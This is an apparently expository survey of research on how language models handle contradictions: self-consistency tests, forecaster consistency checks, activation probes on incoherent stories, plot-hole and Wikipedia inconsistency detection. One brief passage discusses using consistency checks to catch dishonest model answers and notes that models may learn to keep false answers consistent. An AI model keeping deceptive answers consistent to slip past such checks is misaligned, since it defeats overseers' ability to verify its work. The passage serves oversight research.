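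A model that fails to apply a definition may be consistently wrong rather than contradicting itself. To test for contradiction, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. Without the non-examples, a model could score well by answering yes every time.

With the doubling undone, GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only 1.5% and 2% of cases, so this kind of contradiction was far from universal even in early 2025.

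A second procedure started with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions and answered them, and it also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose. It then graded both kinds of answers, and should have accepted the first kind and rejected the second. Its grades were wrong by this standard 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because any disagreement reveals a mistake in either the answer or the grade, while shared mistakes are not counted. It is better described as a lower bound on mistakes in general, because a model may understand a concept and still get a complicated question about it wrong. In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then fails to endorse that answer.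 Disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two responses is wrong.

The theory also needs stronger evidence about people than the researchers provide. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test a human comparison group on the tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that accuracy shifted similarly for people and models when the framing of an everyday reasoning problem changed, sometimes by a single word, so human understanding may be less consistent than the keystone argument assumes.

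### Consistent models that repeat clinical mistakes

Self-agreement has practical value because many automated systems have a model review its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined whether models that agree with themselves more are also more reliable. They ran 12 kinds of generate-then-judge tests on 10 models, covering 491 concepts. In one kind, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question.

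They adjusted each agreement rate for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a yes-or-no test, 75% agreement scores 0.5. Models scored 0.89 on average when judging whether their own examples of a concept were valid, but no better than chance on a test involving correct answers with incomplete explanations. When 200 of the tests were repeated five times, 92% of the results matched each test's most common result, so random variation accounts for some of the disagreement but probably not most of it.

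The researchers then used a set of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made on realistic medical cases. For 440 combinations of model and medical concept, they compared self-agreement with how often the model repeated the mistakes. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in self-agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

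The evidence is weaker than the 440 combinations suggest, because the relationship appears only when comparing models, and there are just ten of them. Within a single model, mistakes were not significantly more common on the concepts where its answers agreed most (p = 0.66). Some other difference between the models could explain the result, and Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that the analysis is not causal.

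The result also weakens substantially without one of the 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and may then endorse it. A model that readily accepts incomplete explanations might also give medical advice that omits important warnings, so the test could be counting a fault as consistency. More generally, a tendency to say yes can look like self-agreement, and the researchers say more work is needed to separate the two.

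The study gives a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as independent confirmation, since the same misconception can affect both the answer and the review. It does not establish that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Despite these limits, consistency checks can reveal an error when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. This interests safety researchers because people may increasingly have to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly, a problem known as scalable oversight.

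Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea first to chess, where programs already play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board usually doesn't change who should win. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its rating changed by more than 0.5. A novice can tell that at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong, without knowing which.

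Language models failed more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Repeating a question word for word produced less than a fifth as many large discrepancies as paraphrasing it, so randomness was not the main cause. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a separate test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

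Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks might also expose dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. This assumption may become less reliable as models get better at keeping false answers consistent. The researchers also warn that a model that passes simple checks may still make errors.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a common scale for violations. It treats the forecasts as prices and calculates how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against them. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

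V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p and q add up to 1, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the cut-off for failing. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of these checks on questions from prediction markets.

Consistency also partly predicted accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The best predictor was a check of whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent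 and more accurate.

The choice of consistency check matters. By the paper's formulas, a forecaster that answers 50% whatever the question passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on opposites. It fails the two checks on conditional probabilities, which were among the best predictors of accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.

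Newer systems still have the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches, on questions published between May and July 2026. A language model with no special training reconciled related forecasts and removed every violation of the rules they checked, but made the Brier score 4% worse. A small model trained for the task reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they withheld the forecaster's written reasoning from that model, the Brier score improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from re-examining the evidence behind the forecasts rather than from making the numbers agree.

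## Incoherent stories and what models register internally

Most of the experiments so far judged models by what they wrote. A model's output can't show whether it missed a conflict because it never represented it, lost it along the way or overrode it, the three possibilities Kurfalı listed. Telling these apart requires looking inside the model. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) looked inside six open models as they processed short stories, half of which contained an event that didn't fit what came before.

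In one story, Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and she later orders a cheeseburger and fries. In the coherent version, Mary has never worried about her diet, and she places the same order. The two versions differ only in the passage that describes Mary, so the sentence about the cheeseburger doesn't show by itself which story is incoherent.

Eighteen of the 25 story pairs come from a psychology experiment on reading, and most of those go back to a 1993 study. The researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. In 15 pairs, a character acts against a stated trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event violates the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm.

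### Reading a property from activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list and estimates whether some property is present:

p(incoherent) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit stories with known labels and leaves the model unchanged.

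De Langis and colleagues trained probes at the last token of the critical sentence and at the last token of the story. They tested each probe on stories it had not been trained on, keeping both versions of a story in the same split. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the event | Probe accuracy at the story's end | Mean rating, coherent | Mean rating, incoherent |
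|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

At the event, the probes separate the two versions well. The ratings barely separate them for three of the models, and the average ratings differ by more than a point only for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B. Asking for a true-or-false answer on whether the story was coherent did not help.

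According to the paper's abstract, the internal separation "disappears by the narrative's end". That is roughly right for the four smaller models, whose probe scores of 60% to 68% on 50 stories are little better than guessing, but the two large models still reach 82%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may lose access to the information as the story goes on, which would be Kurfalı's second explanation. They also point out that the information may stay at the earlier token, where later steps can still retrieve it. The two large models have equal probe scores at the end but quite different ratings, so what a probe can read there doesn't determine the rating.

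The results also do not settle whether reasoning helps. R1-Distill-Llama 8B separates coherent from incoherent stories no better than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B does far better than Qwen2.5 7B, but it belongs to a newer generation, so reasoning may not be the cause. Qwen3 8B's written reasoning also raised false alarms. In one story, it flagged as "a bit odd" that a man who goes for walks does extra workouts before and after them.

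The comparison also favors the probes, which were trained on labeled stories and applied to the one sentence that mattered. A model rating the whole story had neither advantage. Five out of seven might also be a fair rating for a story with a single odd event. Human ratings of the same stories would show how large a gap to expect, but the study doesn't include any.

### Why readable information may go unused

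A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain enough information to separate two sets of texts. It doesn't show that the information is about coherence, or that the model's later computations use it. Similarly, a classifier could learn to identify a caller's accent from a recording of a phone call, but a program that transcribes the call may not use the accent.

The probes may have picked up the description of Mary rather than its conflict with her order. The incoherent stories need an emphatic trait or a definite setting, such as ten years of strict vegetarianism, and the activations may still carry some of that information when the event occurs. A probe placed just before the critical sentence would test this. If it already separated the coherent and incoherent versions, the conflict could not explain that separation.

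Another possibility is that they picked up unexpectedness. De Langis and colleagues tested this with a third version of the stories, which adds a passage explaining the clash. Mary's friend Joan has overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. The cheeseburger should still be somewhat surprising after so much talk of vegetarians, but the story is coherent.

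| Model | Incoherent vs. coherent | Incoherent vs. explained | Coherent vs. explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 81% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 48% | 53% |

The middle column is the researchers' main evidence that the models lack a robust internal representation of coherence. Probes that detected coherence would separate the incoherent stories from the explained ones, but the probes mostly fail to do this.

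The last column complicates this. If the probes were detecting unexpectedness, they should easily separate the explained stories from the coherent ones, where the cheeseburger is unsurprising. They fail at that too. Perhaps the explained stories are only moderately unexpected, and there are too few stories to train a probe on the smaller differences. The results are evidence against a clean signal for coherence, but they don't establish that the signal is unexpectedness instead.

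Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study that used simpler material. The study compared the internal states of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and other models for pairs of sentences from different categories, such as improbable and impossible events. The article concludes that models understand the real world "on a basic level". These categories depend on general knowledge, but Mary's order is incoherent only because of other details about her in the story.

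### Rain in the desert and meat for a vegetarian

The models seemed to respond more strongly when an event violated a story's setting than when it violated a character's trait. De Langis and colleagues think this is because setting violations engage knowledge from training, such as that deserts are dry, while trait violations depend on what the story has established about one character. If so, the models are comparing events more with what is typical in the world than with the story.

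Their first piece of evidence is perplexity, which is the average surprisal of a passage's words, rescaled. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. All six models gave the critical sentence a higher perplexity in the incoherent version. The ratios here are calculated from the averages for the 18 original pairs, which De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) list in a preprint of the same study.

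| Model | Trait: coherent, incoherent | Ratio | Setting: coherent, incoherent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5, 11.3 | 1.7 | 22.1, 35.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3, 11.7 | 1.9 | 16.0, 31.3 | 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12.1, 22.3 | 1.8 | 39.8, 84.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2, 9.3 | 1.5 | 16.4, 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1, 13.3 | 2.2 | 14.5, 27.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.7, 16.8 | 1.7 | 23.7, 49.8 | 2.1 |

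The researchers compared how much perplexity rises when a sentence doesn't fit the story, and the rise is much larger for settings than for traits. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 15.3 for settings and 5.4 for traits. But the sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even when they fitted. The ratio of the perplexity when the sentence doesn't fit to the perplexity when it does is a better measure, because its logarithm is the extra surprisal per word. The ratios are about the same for both kinds of story, and in two of the six models the ratio is higher for traits. So perplexity gives little support to the claimed difference between settings and traits.

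The probes give more. They were generally more accurate on the setting stories, although the researchers had only ten such pairs to work with.

Even if the difference is real, typical world knowledge is only one possible explanation, because both kinds of story require similar information. To notice the inconsistency, the reader needs a piece of general knowledge, such as "vegetarians don't eat beef" or "deserts are dry", and a fact given only in the story, such as Mary's diet or the desert setting.

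Mary might also have given up being vegetarian, or be ordering for a friend. Because her order can be explained away like this, a weaker response to it could be reasonable. But the same is true of some of the setting stories. Rain does fall in deserts, and people sometimes wear old, faded jeans to formal restaurants, as a man does in another of these stories. Without human judgments of how hard each event is to explain away, we can't tell which group has the stronger conflicts.

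De Langis and colleagues argue that people don't share the models' asymmetry. People in the original experiment took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the critical sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, a difference that could easily be chance. But these overall averages don't show whether incoherence slowed people down more in one kind of story than in the other. The researchers left out that comparison because they had too little data to test it, so human readers may have the same asymmetry.

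Invented worlds would give a better test, as de Langis and colleagues suggest. In a story set on a planet where it rains only indoors, knowledge of real weather would not help. If models still responded more strongly to violated settings than to violated traits, stored knowledge could not explain the difference.

### Eighty-five statements and one small model

In Lee's August 2026 study, Gemma 3 4B wrongly flagged 10 of 17 coherent statements as incoherent. When the model sorted 85 statements into four classes, it got 55.3% right. A probe on its layer 18 activations reached a balanced accuracy of 79%, while baselines that used only surface features of the text reached at most 54%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of incoherent statements correctly flagged and the share of coherent ones correctly cleared, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

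Comparing the probe's 79% with the model's 55.3% exaggerates the gap, because the model had to choose between four classes, which is harder than choosing between two. On whether a statement was coherent, the model's own answers had a balanced accuracy of about 67%, which reduces the probe's lead to 12 points. There were only 17 coherent statements, so classifying four of them differently would account for nearly all of that lead.

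There is also a confound, because every coherent statement was a control and none was a philosophical puzzle like the rest of the set. The probe may therefore have learned to separate ordinary statements from ones that sound like puzzles, a difference that simple surface baselines could miss. Adding coherent statements that sound paradoxical, like Bae's circular systems with a solution, would help separate incoherence from sounding like a puzzle.

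### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by altering that information and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) did this with questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models often answer anyway, in this case with 0.

Du and Hu averaged the activations for impossible questions (μ_U) and for answerable ones (μ_A), after removing the main ways in which answerable questions differ among themselves. The difference gives a direction:

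d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖

This single direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 93.9% across 11 models and two subjects, mathematics and code. Comparing hard with easy questions gave only about 61%, so the direction was not just a measure of difficulty.

They then added a multiple of d to the activations of four of the models during writing, a technique called steering. This made Mistral 7B treat more answerable code questions as invalid. The share was 2.1% at the smallest multiple, and 2.1%, 12.5% and 35.4% after each successive doubling, while random directions had almost no effect. Subtracting d on impossible questions that the model had rejected made it answer more of them. This effect was larger than that of a random direction by 44 percentage points for code (based on only 27 questions) and 38 points for mathematics.

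Results were less consistent in the other models. Steering worked in both directions on code for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B, but it failed in both directions on mathematics for Qwen3 14B, and stronger steering often turned the output into nonsense. Du and Hu also tested questions about a passage of text. Adding d to questions that the passage answered had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. They could not reliably measure the effect of subtracting d from questions that the passage did not answer, because the models almost never declined to answer those even without steering. A language model helped label the responses, and people did not check every label.

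Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the impossibility but do not use this information in their answers. They find that d is almost at right angles to the direction that governs refusals of harmful requests, so training a model to refuse such requests would not automatically teach it to act on this signal.

The steering results show that d can affect behavior, but not that amplifying it would make a model better at spotting bad questions. When Mistral 7B rejected more answerable questions, it was raising false alarms. A useful intervention would have to increase the detection rate by more than the false-alarm rate, without anyone telling the system which questions are impossible.

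The questions in that study are also single requests that break a formal rule, not pairs of statements that conflict. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closer to the stories about Mary in *When Context Misleads*. They gave ten models short Dutch texts. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning "again" eats an apple. "Again" is wrong, because she didn't eat an apple the first time. All the models gave "apple" a higher probability here than in a version that had mentioned only pears up to that point, so the irrelevant mention of an apple made the incoherence harder to register. People show a similar effect in their eye movements.

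Takmaz and colleagues also identified attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words, that behaved differently in coherent and incoherent texts. Disabling the heads found in one experiment affected results in others. This suggests that the model uses some of the same components to process different kinds of incoherent text, which a probe alone could not show.

Experiments that replace activations need careful controls. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied questions on which a probe could read the direction of cause and effect with at least 94% accuracy while models gave wrong yes-or-no answers. The same models were almost always right when choosing between options A and B, so the answer format again mattered. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly, the paper replaced the model's activations at one layer with those from a related question. As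 a control, it also used activations from a random question, and even these flipped 13 of the 42 answers. With only two possible answers, any disturbance to the original activations will make some wrong answers right.

*Represented but misread* (2026) moves activations between versions of the same model and concludes that the training a model receives after it has learned from raw text changes how it reads out what it represents. If this also holds for coherence, a company could improve a model's reports of conflicts without first improving its grasp of the story. Nobody has shown this for the paired stories, since de Langis and colleagues read the activations but did not change them.

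### Plot holes in fairy tales

The paired stories are short, and each has one conflict in a fixed place. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) made a harder test from real fairy tales, myths and other short stories. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story rules out:

isTrue(f, F ∖ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

Here f is the story, F is everything it states, and φ is one of those statements. φ is an error if the rest of F implies that it is false. A famous example is Dr. Watson's war wound, which moves from his arm to his leg in the Sherlock Holmes stories. The researchers also allow for ordinary background beliefs, much as Ritter and colleagues did with K.

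They created the errors in six steps:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts from the first act and keeps those of moderate importance to the plot.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of those facts were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o, which is told which lines have changed, checks five times whether they cause an error. The story survives if it finds one at least four times.
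6. At least three people judge whether the error is real, and the majority decides.

About 70% of the stories that reached the last step passed, leaving 207 flawed stories. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unedited ones. The table shows how well people and models distinguished the flawed stories from the unedited ones. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates. In the last column, an answer about a flawed story gets credit only if it also identifies a sentence containing the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. A system that never reported an error would score 50% on this measure.

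| | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, with the right sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 64% | 12% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 83% | 31% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check | 74% | 63% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 88% | 56% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 73% | 87% | 41% | 66% |
| o1, low effort | 71% | 44% | 3% | 65% |
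| o1, high effort | 69% | 40% | 3% | 64% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 55% | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 57% | 31% | 47% |

The human readers were nine undergraduates studying English, who judged 50 of the stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as accurate as they were but made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked details, while models misread characters' motives, miscounted who was still alive or treated magic as an error. When a character said he would "not try any suit more than once" and then tried several suits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly called it a contradiction.

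Ahuja and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning brings minimal gains, but its effects varied considerably by model. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini reported errors far more often. It pointed to the right sentences in 25% of flawed stories, up from 12%, but its false alarms rose even more. Reasoning improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance by reducing false alarms while leaving the detection rate almost unchanged. More effort made hardly any difference to o1's results.

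A classifier that compared every pair of sentences flagged all the flawed stories but also nearly all the clean ones, for an accuracy of 53%. Two sentences from a story can easily look contradictory when the events between them explain the change.

All 14 models that the researchers checked scored slightly lower on longer stories in the main set, and the correlation was statistically significant for 13. The researchers then built a second set of 200 fairy tales, averaging about 2,700 words, compared with 730 in the main set. On this second set, the best model, o1, had an accuracy of 61%, or 53% when it also had to find the right sentences. Always answering "no error" would have scored 51%. o3-mini at high effort fell to 45% and 7% on the same two measures.

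Length may not fully explain that drop. The lead author alone checked about two thirds of the longer flawed stories, so their labels are probably less reliable, and the unedited fairy tales, being longer, may also contain more mistakes of their own. The researchers did not test people on the longer set.

A model might also pick out the flawed stories without detecting the contradiction. The unedited stories are old and freely available online, so a model may remember the original plot and notice a change, much as it can use stored facts in other tests. The flawed stories also contain passages written by GPT-4 Turbo, which may stand out from the older prose. These cues help less when the model must identify the two conflicting sentences. Rewriting part of each clean story without introducing an error would be a stronger control.

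All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on stories that models had written. It flagged 14% of the original short stories and between 27% and 53% of modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them. In one summary of a fairy tale, Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the part where a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, so the dragon is still asleep when he is next described as chasing the prince.

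*Lost in Stories* (2026) examined such errors in longer stories, using 2,000 prompts and an automated checker. The errors most often concerned facts and time, and they tended to appear around the middle of a story. They also occurred in passages where the model had been less certain about the next word. That uncertainty might help an editor decide which passages to check first, but a model can also be uncertain because the story could go in many directions.

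## Contradictions in Wikipedia and in long documents

In most of the tests described so far, researchers give the model the conflicting statements in a pair, a short list or a story. Someone checking an encyclopedia or an annual report has to find them first, and they may be a hundred pages apart or in different articles. Many statements that seem to conflict concern different people or different years, so the checker also has to confirm that both concern the same thing at the same time before comparing them.

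### One architect's age

According to Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, when Brazil's education minister chose him to design a new ministry building in Rio de Janeiro. A reader who sees only that sentence has no reason to doubt it, but the article on Costa gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 33 or 34 at the time.

That article is easy to find here because its title is Costa's name. It lists the Rio ministry building, designed with Niemeyer, among his major works, so it is about the same Lúcio Costa. The arithmetic matters only once this is established. A man born in February 1902 turned 34 in 1936, so at least one of the two articles is wrong.

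The example comes from Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, which also describes an apparent contradiction that disappears once the people are correctly identified. The article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, while a separate article says that Jonathan Browning, also a gunmaker, was born in 1805. The man born in 1805 was John's father, and the other was his half-brother. A system that matched the names and compared the years would wrongly report a contradiction.

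### How CLAIRE searches and compares

Semnani and colleagues define the task for a single fact f in a collection of documents C. The fact is inconsistent with the collection if

∃E ⊆ C such that E refutes f

which means that some set of documents E in the collection contradicts it. One contradicting passage is enough to show that a fact is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent would require checking the whole collection.

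Fact-checking programs usually treat their source as consistent, so they can stop at the first good piece of evidence. In one case, a Wikipedia article supports the claim that a French nobleman received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title 23 years earlier. A program that found the article first would mark the claim as true without checking the table.

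Their own system, CLAIRE, keeps looking. It is built around a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, and works as follows:

1. The model writes a search query and receives 15 passages from Wikipedia.
2. It considers whether any of them conflicts with the fact, and decides what to look for next.
3. If a name could refer to several people or things, it can look up how they differ. If a term is unfamiliar, such as the tie-break rules in tennis, it can request an explanation.
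4. After at most ten steps, it gives the fact a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and shows its evidence to a human reader.

### Labeling 955 facts

Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide to test such systems, using a copy of English Wikipedia dated November 2024. They drew 10,000 short passages from articles that Wikipedia's volunteers consider especially important, and GPT-4o split these into 89,300 facts. Most facts conflict with nothing, so a simple search program discarded those for which it found no sign of a conflict. That left 1,880 facts, or 955 after badly extracted ones were removed.

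The researchers and 17 paid annotators with graduate degrees labeled these facts. They saw the passages CLAIRE had found, along with one argument that the fact was consistent and another that it wasn't. The paid annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. In total, 331 facts (34.7%) were labeled "inconsistent". Because the facts had been filtered, that share is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole.

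Numbers account for 54.7% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, and in 42% of those the figures differ by a single unit, such as one year. The labels depend on how much leeway a reader allows. One statement dates the first readable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, while a list elsewhere dates it to about 2690 BC, roughly ten years after that century ended. WikiCollide counts this as an inconsistency, although "about" could cover the difference. New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 is given as both $2 and $1.70 in 2023 dollars, but WikiCollide does not count this as an inconsistency, because one of the values may be rounded. A system could compare both pairs correctly and still give one of them a different label.

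The table shows results on the test half of WikiCollide. The two simpler systems search without CLAIRE's repeated steps, then judge the passages they find either all together or one at a time.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 75.1% |
| Simple search, passages judged together | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| Simple search, passages judged one at a time | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Always answering "consistent" | 59.0% | 50.0% |

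CLAIRE's lead over the simpler systems is small, and each result comes from a single run on 478 facts. The labeling may also favor CLAIRE slightly, since annotators were more likely to notice a conflict if CLAIRE had found the relevant passage.

### Retrieval, knowledge or comparison

A system can fail on WikiCollide because it doesn't find the conflicting passage, lacks the background knowledge to interpret it, or compares the two statements badly. Semnani and colleagues did not measure these failures separately, but some of their experiments on the other half of the data give clues.

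Sorting the retrieved passages by relevance raised AUROC slightly, by 2.0 points for the simple system that judges passages together and by 2.8 points for CLAIRE. WikiCollide probably understates retrieval problems, though, because it includes only facts for which a simple search had already found a possible conflict.

The choice of judging model mattered more. With the simple system, AUROC was 78.5% for GPT-4o, 77.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 70.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. In CLAIRE, o3-mini was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o (76.3% against 76.5%) but had a much lower AUROC (68.1% against 80.9%). There, o3-mini gave almost every fact a score close to 0 or 1, and such scores rank facts poorly even when the yes-or-no verdicts are good.

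The errors also suggest problems with knowledge and comparison. All the systems often confused people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also flagged rounded numbers, facts about different periods, and a Japanese album title and its English translation as contradictions. Sometimes it did the same with differences of opinion, such as "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round". Semnani and colleagues count that as an error, but under de Marneffe's guidelines, a system should flag conflicting opinions.

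Giving a system the conflicting passage would show how much of the remaining error comes from retrieval. If its scores barely improved, finding the passage would not be the main difficulty.

### How much of Wikipedia conflicts with itself

To estimate how common inconsistencies are, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%.

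The researchers describe the result as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE may have missed conflicts among the other 656 facts. But sampling error means the true rate could also be lower, so the firmest claim the data support is closer to "at least 1.6%", which would still amount to tens of millions of facts. The researchers also report a higher rate for history (17.7%) than for mathematics (5.6%), but those figures are for facts that CLAIRE flagged, not ones that people confirmed.

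As with the tax files, even a low false-alarm rate matters when conflicts are rare. CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent facts in the sample, but those 21 facts make up almost half of its flags.

These conflicts also affect tests of factual knowledge that use Wikipedia as their source of correct answers. Semnani and colleagues use the same method to estimate that 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA have an answer that Wikipedia contradicts somewhere. They estimate that it also contradicts 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test. A model that gives the other answer to one of these questions loses credit even though that answer is also in Wikipedia.

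CLAIRE's flags can still help a person who checks them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent 30 minutes on one article with CLAIRE built into their browser, and 30 minutes on another with any other tools, including chatbots. They recorded 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it increased their confidence. The researchers had chosen articles that contained several inconsistencies, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a typical page, where a larger share of the flags would be false. Even on these articles, false alarms were among the editors' main complaints.

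### What helped GPT-4 find a planted sentence

Searching a single document is easier than searching all of Wikipedia, because the model can read the whole text at once. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested this kind of search with ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts of up to about 2,200 tokens. GPT-4 wrote the planted contradictions, and a program either inserted each one into a document or replaced an original sentence with it. The collection also has 442 consistent documents.

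GPT-4's success on the inconsistent documents depended heavily on how the researchers put the question:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Say whether the document contradicts itself | 8.0% |
| Say whether it does, and quote the evidence | 35.6% |
| Pick the five most suspicious sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70.2% |
| Find the sentence that contradicts a given one | 77.2% |

In the yes-or-no task, the model nearly always answered "no". But when told that a contradiction existed, it could usually identify the planted sentence within five guesses, whereas five random guesses would have succeeded only 16% of the time. Much of the failure on the yes-or-no task therefore came from GPT-4's tendency not to report contradictions rather than from an inability to find them. The last row is closer to a pure test of comparison, and the model still missed nearly a quarter of the conflicts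 there.

Li and colleagues also sorted the contradictions into eight types, some of which overlap. The table shows how often GPT-4 included the planted sentence among its five choices.

| Type | Example | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | All donors are aged 20 to 45; one donor is 70. | 87.7% |
| Negation | Zully donated a kidney; she never donated one. | 85.1% |
| Content | The kidney went to a stranger; it went to a close friend. | 74.7% |
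| Relation | Jane and Tom are married; Jane is Tom's sister. | 72.0% |
| Factual | A road is in New York; the same road is in California. | 66.7% |
| Opinion | A doctor praised a project; the doctor disliked it. | 61.4% |
| Causal | I slam the door; after I do that, it opens. | 55.6% |
| Emotion | Rescuers searched worriedly; they searched happily. | 50.0% |

The model did best when numbers or a "not" made the conflict explicit. It did worst on emotions and causes, where further information can often resolve the apparent conflict. For example, a door that someone slammed can be open later in the story if it was opened again.

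### Finding the evidence

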